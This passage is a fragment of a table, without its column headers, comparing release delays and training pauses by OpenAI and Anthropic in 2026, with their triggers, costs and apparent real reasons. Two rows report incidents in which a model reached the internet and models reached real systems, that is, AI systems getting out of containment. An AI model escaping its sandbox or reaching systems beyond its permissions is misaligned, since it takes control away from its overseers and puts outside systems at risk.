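| **OpenAI's safety committee can delay releases** | The committee asks | Delays of undisclosed length | Yes, at least twice | Probably the rule itself |
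| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, August 2026** | Critical capability | Two weeks of some training; largest run held until 28 August | Disputed | The Hugging Face attack, with the framework as a second reason |
| **OpenAI's pause, September 2026** | A model reached the internet; no known promise | 11 days of training and internal use | Nothing to keep | The incident |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026** | Inadequate safeguards | Sales from a planned October launch | Consistent with the framework | Poor test results and fear of another incident |
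| **Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026** | Inadequate security; Anthropic dropped the general duty in February | More than a month | Not required, if it came after February | Fear of theft |
| **Anthropic suspends tests and risky training, summer 2026** | Models reached real systems; no known promise | Some evaluations and training | Nothing to keep | The incidents, with a share offering ahead |
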